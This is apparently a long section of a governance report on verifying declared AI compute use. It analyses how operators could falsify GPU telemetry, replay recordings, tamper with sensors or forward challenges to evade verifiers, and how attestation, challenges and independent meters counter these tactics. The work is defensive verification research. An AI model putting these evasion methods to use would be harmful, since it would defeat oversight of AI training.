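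*Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) reports a test of an Apple M5 laptop chip running three workloads for seven minutes each. The one-stage equation matched every temperature curve to within 1 °C, which supports the model's general form. But the fitted time constant was 20 seconds for one workload and 45 seconds for another, probably because the fans changed speed. A verifier who assumed a fixed time constant would therefore find mismatches in true readings.

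Data-centre cooling can need a more detailed model. *HeatCache* (2026), which schedules inference on liquid-cooled servers, models heat flow in four linked stages, from the silicon to the radiator. The silicon can warm within moments while the coolant takes much longer, so a sudden rise of a few degrees isn't proof of forgery. To fit the model, HeatCache holds each GPU's power at a series of fixed levels and records how the temperature responds. A verifier could calibrate a coherence test this way during an inspection, but the operator could make the same measurements at any time.

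The values have to come from the equipment under inspection. In *A Physics-Aware Framework for Short-Term GPU Power Forecasting of AI Data Centers*, AlShaikh Saleh, Chawla and colleagues (2026) fitted a model with two linked stages, one for the GPUs and one for their memory, to data from the MIT Supercloud. Their values describe a whole rack and imply a time constant of about three hours, so they would be useless for checking one chip. The data also lacked the temperature of the cooling air, so they assumed a constant 27 °C. In the example above, a five-degree error in the air temperature would shift the power estimate by 100 watts.

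### Agreement among neighbouring chips

When chips in a server share cooling, hiding one chip's heat may mean falsifying its neighbours' readings as well. Suppose one chip sits behind another in an airflow of 0.05 kilograms a second. It takes about 1,000 joules to warm a kilogram of air by one degree. If the front chip goes from 300 to 700 watts, the air reaching the second chip warms by 400 / (0.05 × 1,000), or 8 degrees. The second chip will eventually run about 8 degrees hotter, even if its own work doesn't change. If the operator still reported 300 watts for the front chip, the verifier could ask why the second chip had warmed up. The effect would be much weaker in a server that supplied each chip with its own coolant.

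Chips that share a model also depend on one another's work. If a 70-billion-parameter model is split across four chips, all four take part in generating every token, so readings that show one chip idle for an hour while the other three serve users are implausible.

Readings can also differ between chips for innocent reasons. In Kim and colleagues' stalled training run, the utilization readings differed for three hours, though all were accurate. Readings from chips that serve separate users need not match from second to second.

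### Crude invention, partial alteration and stale values

Coherence tests work best against careless forgeries. If someone invents each of the nine readings separately, the temperature won't follow the power and the power won't fit the clock speed. A few minutes of readings should be enough to detect the mismatch.

A verifier can catch an operator who alters only some of the readings by checking them against each other. Suppose a chip trains at 700 watts and the operator reports 300, but leaves the temperature reading alone. The chip settles at 65 °C, 20 degrees hotter than it should at 300 watts. A verifier who tolerates a mismatch of five degrees, to allow for warm air and changing fan speeds, would still notice this. But an operator who understated the power by less than 100 watts would stay within the tolerance.

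Stale values are the easiest to spot. If the reporting software keeps sending the same power figure while the temperature rises and falls, the two readings soon disagree. If all nine readings freeze, the stream stays constant for hours, although even an idle chip's readings change with room temperature. Readings can also freeze by accident, for example when the monitoring program crashes.

The tests can't be very strict, because true readings sometimes look impossible. While running the imitation miner, the L40S drew twice its idle power but reported 0% utilization throughout. While running another program that copied data off the machine, the chip drew less power than when idle. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* treats such combinations as signs of malicious software, but they also give a verifier reason not to assume that odd readings are false.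 AlShaikh Saleh and colleagues found something similar in ordinary AI work on the Supercloud. Power sometimes dropped by more than 15% while utilization stayed high, although the GPUs were well below the temperatures at which they must slow down to avoid damage.

A skilled forger could use the same physical models to generate all nine readings together. The forgery would still need the small irregularities of a real sensor, such as the gaps in an A100's power sampling that Yang and colleagues found. A verifier who knew those irregularities better than the forger might have an advantage. The forger could remove that advantage by replaying a real recording, which already contains the irregularities.

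### Why a replay passes

Suppose the operator records a chip's readings for a day while it serves a chatbot, then sends that recording to the verifier while the chip trains a model. The power fits the clock speed, the temperature follows the power with the right delay, and the sensor shows its usual quirks, because the readings came from a real chip. If the operator recorded the whole server at once, the neighbouring chips' readings are consistent as well.

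A test that uses only the readings must give a replayed recording the same result as the original. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest recordings, it will flag about 1% of replayed ones. A stricter test would flag more of both, so it wouldn't help tell them apart.

A signature check that relies on the operator's readings is especially poor at catching a replay of the declared work, because it is designed to accept readings that match that work. Kimpson's check avoids this problem by using the verifier's own probe.

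A verifier may still catch a careless replay. An operator who repeated a one-hour recording for ninety days would send the same readings 2,160 times, and a verifier who kept them all could find the repeats with a simple search. But an operator with 15,000 chips doing permitted work has a constant supply of new recordings and need not repeat any. The verifier might also notice a chip that appeared busy when demand for the chatbot was low, but demand tends to follow a similar pattern every day, so this check offers little protection if the operator chooses recordings with any care.

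The switch to the recording is another possible weakness. Suppose the example chip is training at 65 °C when the operator switches to a recording made at 300 watts and 45 °C. The reported temperature drops 20 degrees at once. A verifier who predicts the temperature from the last true reading and the reported power will at first see a 20-degree mismatch. But the prediction also cools towards 45 °C, so the mismatch shrinks to 7.4 degrees after 20 seconds and to one degree after a minute. With a tolerance of five degrees, the alarm lasts about 28 seconds. If the verifier missed it or put it down to a fault, the thermal check would not reveal the recording later, because the readings look normal for as long as the recording lasts.

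### Results from control theory

Engineers who protect power grids and factories have studied both problems mathematically. Grid operators compare meter readings with a model of the grid in order to find faulty meters. They first estimate the state of the grid, x̂, from the readings z. They then calculate the readings that this state should produce, Hx̂, where the matrix H describes how the grid is connected, and look at the size of the difference:

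‖z − Hx̂‖

If it exceeds a threshold, they conclude that some of the readings are bad.

*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that this test can miss deliberate errors completely. An attacker who knows how the grid is connected can choose false readings that fit the model just as well as the true ones but describe a different state. For example, suppose two lines carry 100 and 60 megawatts into a substation, and a third meter shows the total of 160. If the attacker raises only the first reading to 120, the sum is wrong, but raising the total to 180 as well makes the three readings agree again, although two of them are false.

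An attacker may need to alter only a few meters. In the extended journal version of their paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) simulated a standard test grid with 1,122 meters. Altering ten was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one part of the estimated state. They also showed that attackers can do more damage by exploiting the small errors the test tolerates. An operator could exploit the five-degree tolerance in the thermal check in the same way.

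They stress that such an attack on a real grid would be difficult. The attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes often and is normally available only in control centres, and must reach meters that may be inside guarded substations. They also used a simplified, linear model of the grid, which is less accurate for large systems. An operator of AI chips doesn't face the first two obstacles, because it knows how its own data centre is arranged and the readings pass through its software.

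A replay requires less knowledge. Mo and Sinopoli's *Secure control against replay attacks* (2009) studies an attacker who records a control system's sensor readings during normal operation and plays them back while interfering with the system. The paper compares this to burglars who show the guards an old security video. The attacker only needs to know that the system is supposed to be in a steady state, not how it works.

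Liu, Mo and Johansson's *Active Detection against Replay Attack* shows mathematically when an ordinary detector fails. The detector predicts each sensor reading from the earlier readings and the commands sent to the system, and raises an alarm if the errors are too large. If the mismatch between the predictions and the replayed recording fades away, the detection rate falls to the false-alarm rate, so the detector is no more likely to raise an alarm during an attack than during normal operation. If the mismatch grows, the detection rate approaches 100%. In the thermal example, the mismatch faded within about a minute, which favours the attacker.

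The theorem assumes a linear system in a steady state with a standard kind of random noise. A GPU whose workload changes from second to second doesn't fit that description well, so the exact condition may not carry over. But the theorem's detector can compare the readings with the commands the system received, which a verifier who sees only the readings can't do.

*Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) attributes the difficulty of detecting replayed signals to their statistical similarity to true ones. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues) finds that passive monitoring can also fail against attackers who know the system's model and can access some of its inputs and outputs. Both papers recommend that the defender act on the system and check how it responds. For AI chips, this would mean sending the chip unpredictable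 challenges, along with using signed readings and independent meters.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on falsified GPU telemetry, so there are no measured detection rates for coherence tests on GPUs and no estimates of how long a capable team would need to produce a convincing false stream. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the hardware prevents falsification, and Gargiulo and Kulp describe the threat without testing it. Physics, logic and results from other kinds of systems suggest that crude forgeries would fail and complete replays would pass. They don't show how well a verifier could recognize forgeries between these extremes, such as a careful simulation that wasn't copied from a real recording. To test this, one team could generate false readings for a server while another tried to tell them from true ones. The test wouldn't require hiding any actual training.

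## What would tie reported readings to the real chip at the real time?

A replayed recording came from a real chip, so it passes tests that use only the readings. To catch a replay, a verifier needs evidence of which chip produced each reading and when. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that their classifier would need against an operator who owns the machines: a protected path from the sensors to the monitoring software, a signature on every report, and a check that nobody has replaced the software.

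### Three protections

A protected path for readings bypasses the driver, which the operator controls. Approved firmware on the chip reads the sensor and passes the value straight to the component that signs it. This stops anyone from inventing readings on the server, but the component would still sign a false value from the sensor itself.

As with attestation, a signature made with a key held in the chip exposes any later change to the report, such as 700 watts altered to 300. But the signature stays valid, so signing alone doesn't stop someone from sending yesterday's report again today. To prevent this, the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the chip signs along with the report. If the verifier sends the nonce at noon and receives the signed reply one second later, the chip must have signed it within that second.

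The nonce shows when the chip signed the report, not when it took the readings. If the operator's software supplies the readings and the chip signs them, the operator can combine yesterday's readings with today's nonce. The signature is therefore useful only if protected firmware also reads the sensors.

The operator could also hold back reports. If a chip signed one report a minute, each report would cover 60 sets of nine readings, or 540 numbers. If the chip numbered its reports, the verifier would notice a missing one. The operator could still blame a network fault, so an agreement would need to limit how many reports could be missing.

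The third protection, secure boot, stops the operator from replacing the monitoring software. Rahman and Tajdari want it to check the classifier as well as the program that collects the readings. A verifier could avoid part of this problem by running the classifier on its own computers, so that the operator's servers only forward signed reports.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that attestation covers the software a machine loads at launch. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that software an hour later may leave the measurement unchanged. The attestation report on AMD's server processors helps a little. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), the latest version of the report lists which security fixes were active at launch and which are active when the processor produces it.

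### A genuine signature on a false reading

Even if all three protections work, the signature proves only which key signed the report. If someone altered a chip's power sensor to show half the true value, the sensor would show 350 watts while the chip trained at 700, and the approved firmware would sign "350 watts" with a genuine key and today's nonce.

The chip would still be hotter than it should be at 350 watts, so the attacker would also have to alter the temperature sensor and keep its readings consistent with the reported power as the work changed.

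Signing therefore makes falsification much harder, though not impossible. One program can rewrite unsigned readings for 5,000 chips, but falsifying signed readings by altering the sensors means working on 5,000 circuit boards. The main exception is a flaw that lets an attacker change the firmware on every chip of the same model. Physical attacks are also a bigger concern here than in ordinary cloud computing, because the suspect has unlimited access to the machines. Monfared and colleagues point out that NVIDIA explicitly says its confidential computing mode doesn't defend against advanced physical attacks.

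### What NVIDIA's chips sign today

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can already produce signed reports that include a nonce. Each report contains 64 records, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). Each record holds a hash (a short fingerprint) of a component such as the firmware or its configuration, and the verifier compares this hash with a list of approved values. The chip derives its signing key from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, so changing the firmware also changes the key.

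NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results a verifier gets from checking a report, including whether the firmware and driver match approved versions, whether the nonce matches, whether secure boot is on, and whether the debugging tools are enabled. The list does not include power, temperature or utilization. A valid report can show that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, but not whether it is training.

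To add telemetry, NVIDIA would need to define a different kind of signed message, not just add another record. The existing check works because approved firmware has a known hash, but a chip's power at a given second has no approved value to compare it with.

An industry standard doesn't fill the gap either. The attestation profile from the Open Compute Project, a group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, requires a nonce, the debugging state, an identifier for the profile and the measurements, but not power or temperature.

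NVIDIA collects the missing readings in a separate product, Fleet Intelligence, which lets owners monitor their GPUs through an NVIDIA cloud service. Converge Digest reported its general release in May 2026. The table compares the signed attestation report with NVIDIA's list of the data the Fleet Intelligence software collects.

| Information | Signed attestation report | Fleet Intelligence data |
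|---|---|---|
| Firmware and driver versions | Yes | Yes |
| Secure boot and debugging state | Yes | No |
| Power and total energy | No | Yes |
| Temperature and clock speeds | No | Yes |
| Utilization and matrix-circuit activity | No | Yes |
| NVLink and PCIe traffic | No | Yes |

Fleet Intelligence collects more than Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings. But NVIDIA describes on-chip signing only for the attestation evidence, which the service checks daily or on demand. The telemetry comes from a program on the customer's server, so a valid integrity check in the morning would not show whether that afternoon's power readings were true.

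The customer also controls most of the arrangement. NVIDIA calls the service optional and leaves customers to install the software. The source code is public, so a customer can check what the software collects, but an operator could also modify it. According to the code's documentation (NVIDIA, 2026), the program can save readings to a file or send them to other servers, as well as to NVIDIA. These choices are sensible for owners who want to find faulty chips and have no reason to deceive themselves, but a verifier would be dealing with an owner who might have reason to deceive the verifier.

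The running total of energy restarts when someone reloads the driver, so a verifier would need a record of every reload. Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It also monitors Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, which NVIDIA's separate tools can attest.

AMD's server processors offer a partial workaround. Their signed report has 64 bytes for data supplied by the customer's software, enough for a hash of a batch of readings and a nonce. The report could then show that an approved monitoring program had submitted that batch at that time, but not that the GPU had given the program true readings. The report covers AMD's processors, not its Instinct accelerators, so a verifier would need separate evidence of what those chips or Google's TPUs can sign.

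### Unpredictable challenges

A verifier can also test a chip by requesting a short computation, called a challenge, at a moment the operator can't predict. The verifier knows how long the computation should take and roughly how much power it should draw, and checks both.

For example, the verifier could ask the operator to multiply two 32,768 × 32,768 matrices seventy times on an H100 that the operator has declared idle. Each multiplication takes 2 × 32,768³, or about 7 × 10^13, operations. At half the chip's peak rate, that takes 0.14 seconds, so all seventy take about ten seconds. The chip's power should jump from 100 watts towards 700, and its temperature should climb from 35 to about 47 °C, given the thermal values used earlier. A replayed recording of an idle chip would show neither change.

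This stops a simple replay, but software that sees the challenge arrive could still add a matching jump in power and temperature to the recording. The verifier's own current sensor would prevent that, because the current in the cable would have to change too. The sensor would also connect each signed identity to a physical card. If the verifier challenges one chip and the current rises in another card's cable, something is wrong with the operator's inventory.

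### Puzzles for an untrusted GPU

Monfared and colleagues designed challenges for the worst case, in which the operator may have altered both the server and the GPU. The verifier trusts only its own clock and its own check of the answer. Their four challenges put pressure on different parts of the chip:

| Challenge | What the chip must do | What delays the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hash search | Try inputs until one gives a hash below a target | Other work that uses the memory and general arithmetic circuits |
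| Repeated squaring | Square large numbers many times in sequence | Other work that uses the general arithmetic circuits |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply large random matrices until a result meets a target | Other work that uses the matrix circuits |
| Memory test | Hash a large block of data that should be in the GPU's memory | Moving the block out to make room for something else |

Rahman and Tajdari ran the challenges on an H100 and a T4, an older and much smaller GPU, while language models shared the chip. Larger models caused longer delays. They describe this as a way to detect training, but the models in these tests were doing inference. The results show that a challenge can reveal that a chip is busy, but not what it is running.

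Chance makes the hash search a noisy measure. If an unoccupied chip needs 10 seconds on average to find a solution, it will still take more than 20 seconds about 14% of the time. The verifier has to add up the times for n solutions and compare the total with a limit:

limit = χ² / (2λ) + n × t₀

Here λ is the lowest acceptable number of solutions per second, and t₀ is the network delay for each solution. χ² comes from a standard table, for 2n degrees of freedom and the chosen false-alarm rate. For 20 solutions and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it is about 55.8. With λ at 0.1, the time limit is about 279 seconds plus network delays. A chip with half its capacity diverted to hidden work would need 400 seconds on average and would pass about 7% of the time. One reliable check therefore takes around five minutes.

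The paper's main procedure uses a simpler rule that compares the average time with 1/λ. A chip working at exactly the minimum acceptable rate would fail that test nearly half the time, so a verifier should use the statistical limit instead.

Repeated squaring gives much steadier times because the number of steps is fixed and each step uses the result of the previous one. Matrix multiplication is the closest match to AI work, and the verifier can check an answer with little computation. If the chip returns C as the product A × B, the verifier picks a random vector r and checks whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. A wrong answer passes one check at most half the time and passes all five of five checks at most once in 32 tries. Five checks take about 2,000 times fewer operations than the multiplication. They need a small tolerance because GPUs round their results.

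### The memory test

The memory test gave the clearest result. Monfared and colleagues stored a 60-gigabyte block of random data in an H100's memory, then had the chip hash it together with a fresh nonce. The answer took at least 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the server's ordinary memory instead, because the connection to that memory is slower. Fetching 20 gigabytes over PCIe at 50 gigabytes a second would take 0.4 seconds, while the H100 can read the same amount from its own memory in about 6 milliseconds. In the tests, a 72-billion-parameter model needed so much memory that it pushed part of the block out, which caused a detectable delay.

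This could make large training runs harder to hide. The block leaves only 20 gigabytes of memory free on an 80-gigabyte H100. Full training of the 70-billion-parameter model needs at least 1,120 gigabytes, so it would take 56 of these chips instead of 14.

But the block also takes up memory that honest work needs. When four H100s serve that model, the weights alone take 35 gigabytes on each chip, so a 60-gigabyte block would not fit. The test suits chips that the operator has declared idle. On chips that serve users, the verifier would need a smaller block, which would leave more room for hidden work.

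The memory test had almost no effect on power or speed, because each challenge was brief and came at a random time within two minutes. The other three ran continuously in a ten-minute comparison and used noticeably more power. Two of them, the hash search and repeated squaring, also clearly slowed the language model.

Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds for deciding whether a chip has failed, and report no detection or false-alarm rates. They recorded power only to measure how much the challenges use. It remains untested whether a chip's power readings respond to a challenge as they should.

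### Who answered the challenge?

An operator could forward a challenge to a different chip. Monfared and colleagues make this harder by requiring a calculation whose rounding errors depend on the GPU model. Another GPU of the same model would produce the same errors, and Monfared and colleagues consider this acceptable. In a data centre with 20,000 identical chips, it is a serious weakness, because a few idle chips could compute the responses for many that are training. The verifier could challenge all the chips at once, so that none has time to compute another's response.

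Another approach is to identify the chip by its physical layout. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, describe a program that measures how long each of a GPU's multiprocessors takes to reach different regions of memory. They designed it for cloud customers who want to check what hardware they have rented, and it needs no special access to the machine. Its value to a verifier would depend on whether the pattern of delays can distinguish two chips of the same model.

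One advantage of challenging chips at different times is that it would disrupt synchronous training more than inference. Suppose each of the 5,000 hidden chips has to stop for two seconds once an hour, at a random moment, to answer a challenge. In any given second, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them receives a challenge, and the others must then wait for it before they can combine their gradients. If an iteration normally takes one second, the run would take at least 2.5 times as long. Eight chips that serve a model together would lose less than 0.5% of their time. This is only an estimate, and an operator might avoid the delay by having spare chips answer.

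### When the chips don't add up to the rack

Independent sensors can expose a false reading even when its signature is valid. The simplest comparison is between the power that chips report and the power that enters their rack. In this example, a rack has four servers with eight chips each, and every chip reports 300 watts:

| Item | Power |
|---|---|
| 32 chips, as reported | 9.6 kW |
| Processors, fans and other parts | 6.0–8.0 kW |
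| Losses in the power supplies (5% of the rack's power) | 0.8–0.9 kW |
| Expected rack reading | 16.4–18.5 kW |
| Actual rack reading | 21.0 kW |

After losses, 19.95 kilowatts reach the servers. Subtracting the chips' reported power and the other parts' power leaves 2.35 to 4.35 kilowatts unexplained. If some chips draw 700 watts but report 300, each adds 400 watts to the difference, so six to ten such chips would explain it.

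A smaller false report could go undetected because the verifier's estimate of the other parts' power has a range of 2 kilowatts, which is enough to hide five chips if the true figure is at the bottom of that range. The rack meter also can't show which chips are responsible for a discrepancy.

Real comparisons also have some scatter. In Rahman and Tajdari's desktop test, a straight line fitted to ordinary workloads typically differed from the wall power by 38 watts in any one second. Some of that difference may come from timing, because the paired readings were typically 78 milliseconds apart and the clocks have to agree when power changes quickly.

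The cooling water offers a check that doesn't depend on an electricity meter. If water carries away all the heat from a rack, its temperature rises by:

ΔT = P / (m × c)

P is the power, m is the flow of water in kilograms per second, and c is the 4,186 joules needed to warm a kilogram of water by 1 °C. At half a kilogram per second, the expected rack power would warm the water by 7.8 to 8.9 °C, and the actual 21 kilowatts would warm it by 10 °C. An error of half a degree in the measured warming would shift the estimate by about 1 kilowatt. The water's temperature also responds slowly, so this check is better for measuring average power over several minutes than for detecting the rhythm of training.

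Network traffic can contradict a declaration even when the power readings support it. A counter on the cables between servers would detect the gradients exchanged during full training. It would miss data that stays inside a server on NVLink, and it could miss LoRA's much smaller gradients.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator facing several layers of monitoring must evade them all at once. The argument holds only if the readings reach the verifier separately. If the rack meter, the water sensors and the network switches all report through the operator's management software, one program could make their readings agree.

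The rig that Rahman proposed on Manifund would partly address this problem, because its sensors would not depend on NVIDIA's software or the server's operating system. A research fellow was still assembling it when Rahman wrote the proposal. The rig would test independent sensors but not the protected path and signed readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs, and they leave that hardware for others to develop.

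## What does a mismatch prove?

Readings that a verifier fully trusts can still fail to match the declared work for reasons unrelated to hidden training. An alarm from Kimpson's signature check means only that the chip ran work unlike its declaration. A higher score doesn't make training more likely, because training and non-AI work scored in the same range. The check also flagged every window of a run that calculated updates but discarded them all, so an alarm doesn't show that a model changed.

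### Six possible causes

| Cause | What the readings might show | Evidence that would help identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training | Dips during optimizer updates, more memory in use | Gradients in network traffic, optimizer data in memory |
| Other undeclared work | A pattern unlike both training and the declared work | Job records, contents of memory |
| New software or a new model | A lasting change on every chip that runs the service | Release records, a re-run that reproduces the readings |
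| Failing fan or sensor | One reading drifts away from the others | A trusted meter, a replacement part |
| Power cap | Lower power and clock speed, longer running times | A record of the setting, normal readings once the operator lifts it |
| Tampered chip | Signed power that disagrees with the current in the cable | A firmware check, an unpredictable challenge, physical inspection |

A worn fan can cause the same mismatch as falsified telemetry. The chip in the earlier thermal example settles at 45 °C when it draws 300 watts. If fan wear raises the thermal resistance from 0.05 to 0.07 degrees per watt, the chip settles at 51 °C. A verifier who estimated power from that temperature using the original resistance would get 420 watts, and might suspect the operator of underreporting power. A trusted power meter would still show 300 watts, and a new fan would remove the mismatch.

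Moving the declared work to another chip helps separate software causes from hardware causes. If the mismatch appears on the new chip, the software probably caused it. If it remains on the original chip, the chip or its sensor is faulty, or someone has tampered with one of them. If it appears on neither chip, the operator may have stopped hidden work before the move, although a brief fault would look the same.

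An innocent explanation for a mismatch can be true without ruling out undeclared training. An operator might cap power to stay within the site's electricity supply, but Kimpson also used a lower power limit to disguise training. An operator could also start training just after a software update and blame the update for the change in readings.

### Why most alarms can be false

A classifier with a low false-alarm rate can still be wrong about most of the windows it flags if training is rare. The share of flagged windows that really are training is:

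share = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of all windows that are training (the base rate), d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Take 98.9% and 3.06%, the rates that Rahman and Tajdari report for their classifier, and suppose that 1% of 10,000 windows are training:

| Work in the window | Windows | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 | 99 |
| Anything else | 9,900 | 303 |
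| Total | 10,000 | 402 |

About a quarter of the flagged windows (99 of 402) are training. Raising that share to 90% at the same detection rate would require cutting the false-alarm rate to about 0.11%.

In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97.4% of flagged windows were training. The rates are the same as in the example, but this share implies that a little over half of the test windows were training, instead of 1%. The classifier's probability estimates also need to be corrected for how common training is. If half of the examples the classifier learned from were training, an estimate of 90% should fall to about 8% where only 1% of windows are training.

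The base rate depends on whether the operator is cheating, which is what the verifier wants to find out. In the chatbot data centre, where 5,000 of the 20,000 chips are training, the classifier would flag about 5,400 chips in one round of readings, and 92% of those would be training. If all 20,000 chips served the chatbot as declared, the classifier would still flag about 610, all of them wrongly. The verifier can therefore learn much more from the number of flagged chips than from any single flag.

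Counting flags works less well for a small violation. If 200 chips were training, the classifier would flag about 800 chips in total. A compliant data centre would produce as many flags if its workloads raised the false-alarm rate from 3.06% to 4%. A verifier could rule that out only by measuring the false-alarm rate on that site's permitted work.

### Checking the same chip again

Repeated checks can make a flag much more convincing. Suppose 100 of 10,000 chips train continuously and the verifier looks for chips that the classifier flags several times in a row. The table shows what share of these repeatedly flagged chips would really be training. In the middle column, errors are independent from one check to the next. In the right-hand column, the overall false-alarm rate is the same, but 2% of honest chips run work that the classifier always misclassifies as training.

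| Flags in a row | Independent errors | Some persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 91% | 33% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 33% |

If the errors are persistent, the same 198 honest chips set off an alarm every time, and watching them for another week would repeat the mistake. They might all be running prefill, for example, which one version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier flagged in every one of Kimpson's recordings.

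Windows close together in time are also less independent than they look. In Kimpson's monitor, each five-second window overlaps the next by four seconds, so five flags in a row cover only nine seconds.

A different kind of measurement helps more, if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a check of network traffic detects 90% of the training chips and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, regardless of the classifier's result. Of the chips that the classifier flagged three times, about 87 training chips and 10 honest ones would also fail the network check. Training chips would make up 90% of the chips that failed both checks, up from 33% of those flagged by the classifier alone.

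### How nuclear inspectors treat anomalies

Nuclear inspectors also have to act on evidence with several possible causes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, distinguishes discrepancies from anomalies in its 2022 glossary. A discrepancy is an inconsistency, such as facility records that disagree with what inspectors saw. An anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from diversion, or that keeps the agency from reaching a conclusion about the state. Neither term means that the state has broken its agreement.

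If a plant's measured stock differs significantly from its accounts, the IAEA treats the gap as a possible anomaly and investigates. Finding an innocent cause, such as a recording error, can resolve it. If nobody can explain the gap, the agency may determine that material is missing. *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, an older report from the Pacific Northwest Laboratory, says that anomalies and discrepancies normally have innocent causes. Kimpson proposes treating alarms from AI chips the same way, since an operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declaration.

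The IAEA's list of possible anomalies also includes obstruction, such as denying inspectors access or tampering with their equipment. An AI agreement would need to treat obstruction the same way. Otherwise, an operator with something to hide could respond to an alarm by refusing to explain it.

Computing leaves much less evidence behind than plutonium does, which is an important limit to the analogy. Under the IAEA's additional protocol, inspectors generally give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting a further location. When they are already inspecting a site, they can ask for access to other places on it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. But an operator could clear a chip's memory in seconds, so the verifier would have to preserve evidence automatically.

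*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for verification between rival states, also warns that a mismatch doesn't prove evasion. The cause might instead be a stray particle that flips a bit in memory or a mistake in the checking software. If the parties treat every fault as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement, but alarms will deter operators less if they can all be passed off as faults.

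The draft borrows a rule from cryptography that an operator has no incentive to cheat if the chance of getting caught times the penalty exceeds the gain. If the penalty is five times the gain, a 20% chance of getting caught is enough to remove the incentive. But if the operator can explain away nine out of ten alarms, a monitor that detects 90% of violations gives only a 9% chance of getting caught, which is below that threshold. Investigating alarms well can therefore matter as much as detecting more violations.

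### A graded response

The draft calls for an agreed procedure that moves through increasing levels of disclosure until the parties can attribute the mismatch to an error or to cheating. It leaves the content of the investigation for later. One possible procedure would begin by preserving evidence at the moment of the alarm. Equipment in the data centre would record a hash of the chip's memory and network traffic, while the operator kept the data itself. If the operator later changed the data, it would no longer match the hash. The investigation could then go through four steps:

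1. The verifier records for longer, on several days and with a second kind of sensor. This removes many random errors and costs the operator no further secrets. It may settle nothing if hidden training has stopped.
2. The operator re-runs the work that it claims to have been running, on the same chip, while inspectors watch. They also run a test program whose power use they already know, which can expose a faulty chip or sensor.
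3. Inspectors compare job records, network traffic and stored memory with the hashes. The optimizer's data should make full training recognizable in the stored memory.
4. Specialists remove the chip and compare its circuit board, sensors and firmware with those of a chip they know to be genuine.

A re-run should resolve most false alarms. If the 198 persistently flagged chips all run the same prefill software, one re-run might explain them all. The inspectors could then add the new recordings to the reference, but would have to add them to both parts to avoid the silent failure that Kimpson found. A successful re-run shows only that permitted work could have produced the suspicious readings, so the preserved records matter for checking whether it did.

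Physical inspection is slow, takes the chip out of service and may destroy it. It is also better at confirming tampering than at ruling it out. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* cites researchers who altered a chip by changing only the distribution of impurities in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

### Better measurements expose more secrets

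Inspections also give the inspecting side opportunities to spy. According to an article in War on the Rocks, in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismometers couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to investigate ambiguous signals. The two numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

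Power and magnetic readings can reveal much more than whether a chip is training. Maia and colleagues recovered only a network's structure, but Gargiulo and Kulp also cite attacks that recovered weights from physical signals. Other attacks reconstructed users' text from models that send each token to only a few of their subnetworks. These attacks worked because the choice of subnetworks depends on the text.

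MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* uses a formula from information theory to find the most that such a signal could carry:

C = B × log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the limit in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies the receiver can measure, and SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Suppose the signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise. Power readings taken once a second cover at most 0.5 hertz, so they can carry about 5 bits a second, or 5 megabytes over ninety days. A probe covering 20,000 hertz could carry about 190 gigabytes in the same time, more than the 140 gigabytes of weights in the 70-billion-parameter model.

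A probe would come near that limit only if someone inside the data centre deliberately varied the power to encode information. Ordinary work would reveal far less. But a government that feared sabotage of its software would have to consider such signalling, and the difference between the two limits shows why it might accept slow readings but refuse fast ones.

Rahman and Tajdari describe their once-a-second readings as privacy-preserving. The readings expose less than an inspection of the software would, but memory use, for instance, still gives a rough idea of a model's size. The War on the Rocks article warns that even summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computing is. An adversary could also store the data and learn more from it later with better AI.

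### How much access should inspectors have?

Giving inspectors more access helps them catch cheats and helps honest operators clear their names. When three-quarters of flagged windows have innocent explanations, an operator who can't show inspectors anything may remain under suspicion. Lawfare also argues on commercial grounds that companies following safety rules need robust evidence that their competitors aren't gaining an advantage by secretly breaking them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* favours inspectors who work alongside staff, question them and examine the hardware, and argues that this would make unapproved training extremely difficult to hide.

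The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is less confident about what inspectors can see for themselves, because a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Interviews could still help, since a large training run involves many people, any of whom might talk. But interviews would be weaker evidence in a state that could punish employees for speaking.

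The main objection to intrusive monitoring is that the same chips may do permitted research, commercial work and intelligence analysis. According to the War on the Rocks article, a monitor could learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security. A government might reject an agreement that exposed this, or accept it only for unimportant data centres. Slightly weaker monitoring that covers the important ones could then be more useful.

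### Releasing only a verdict

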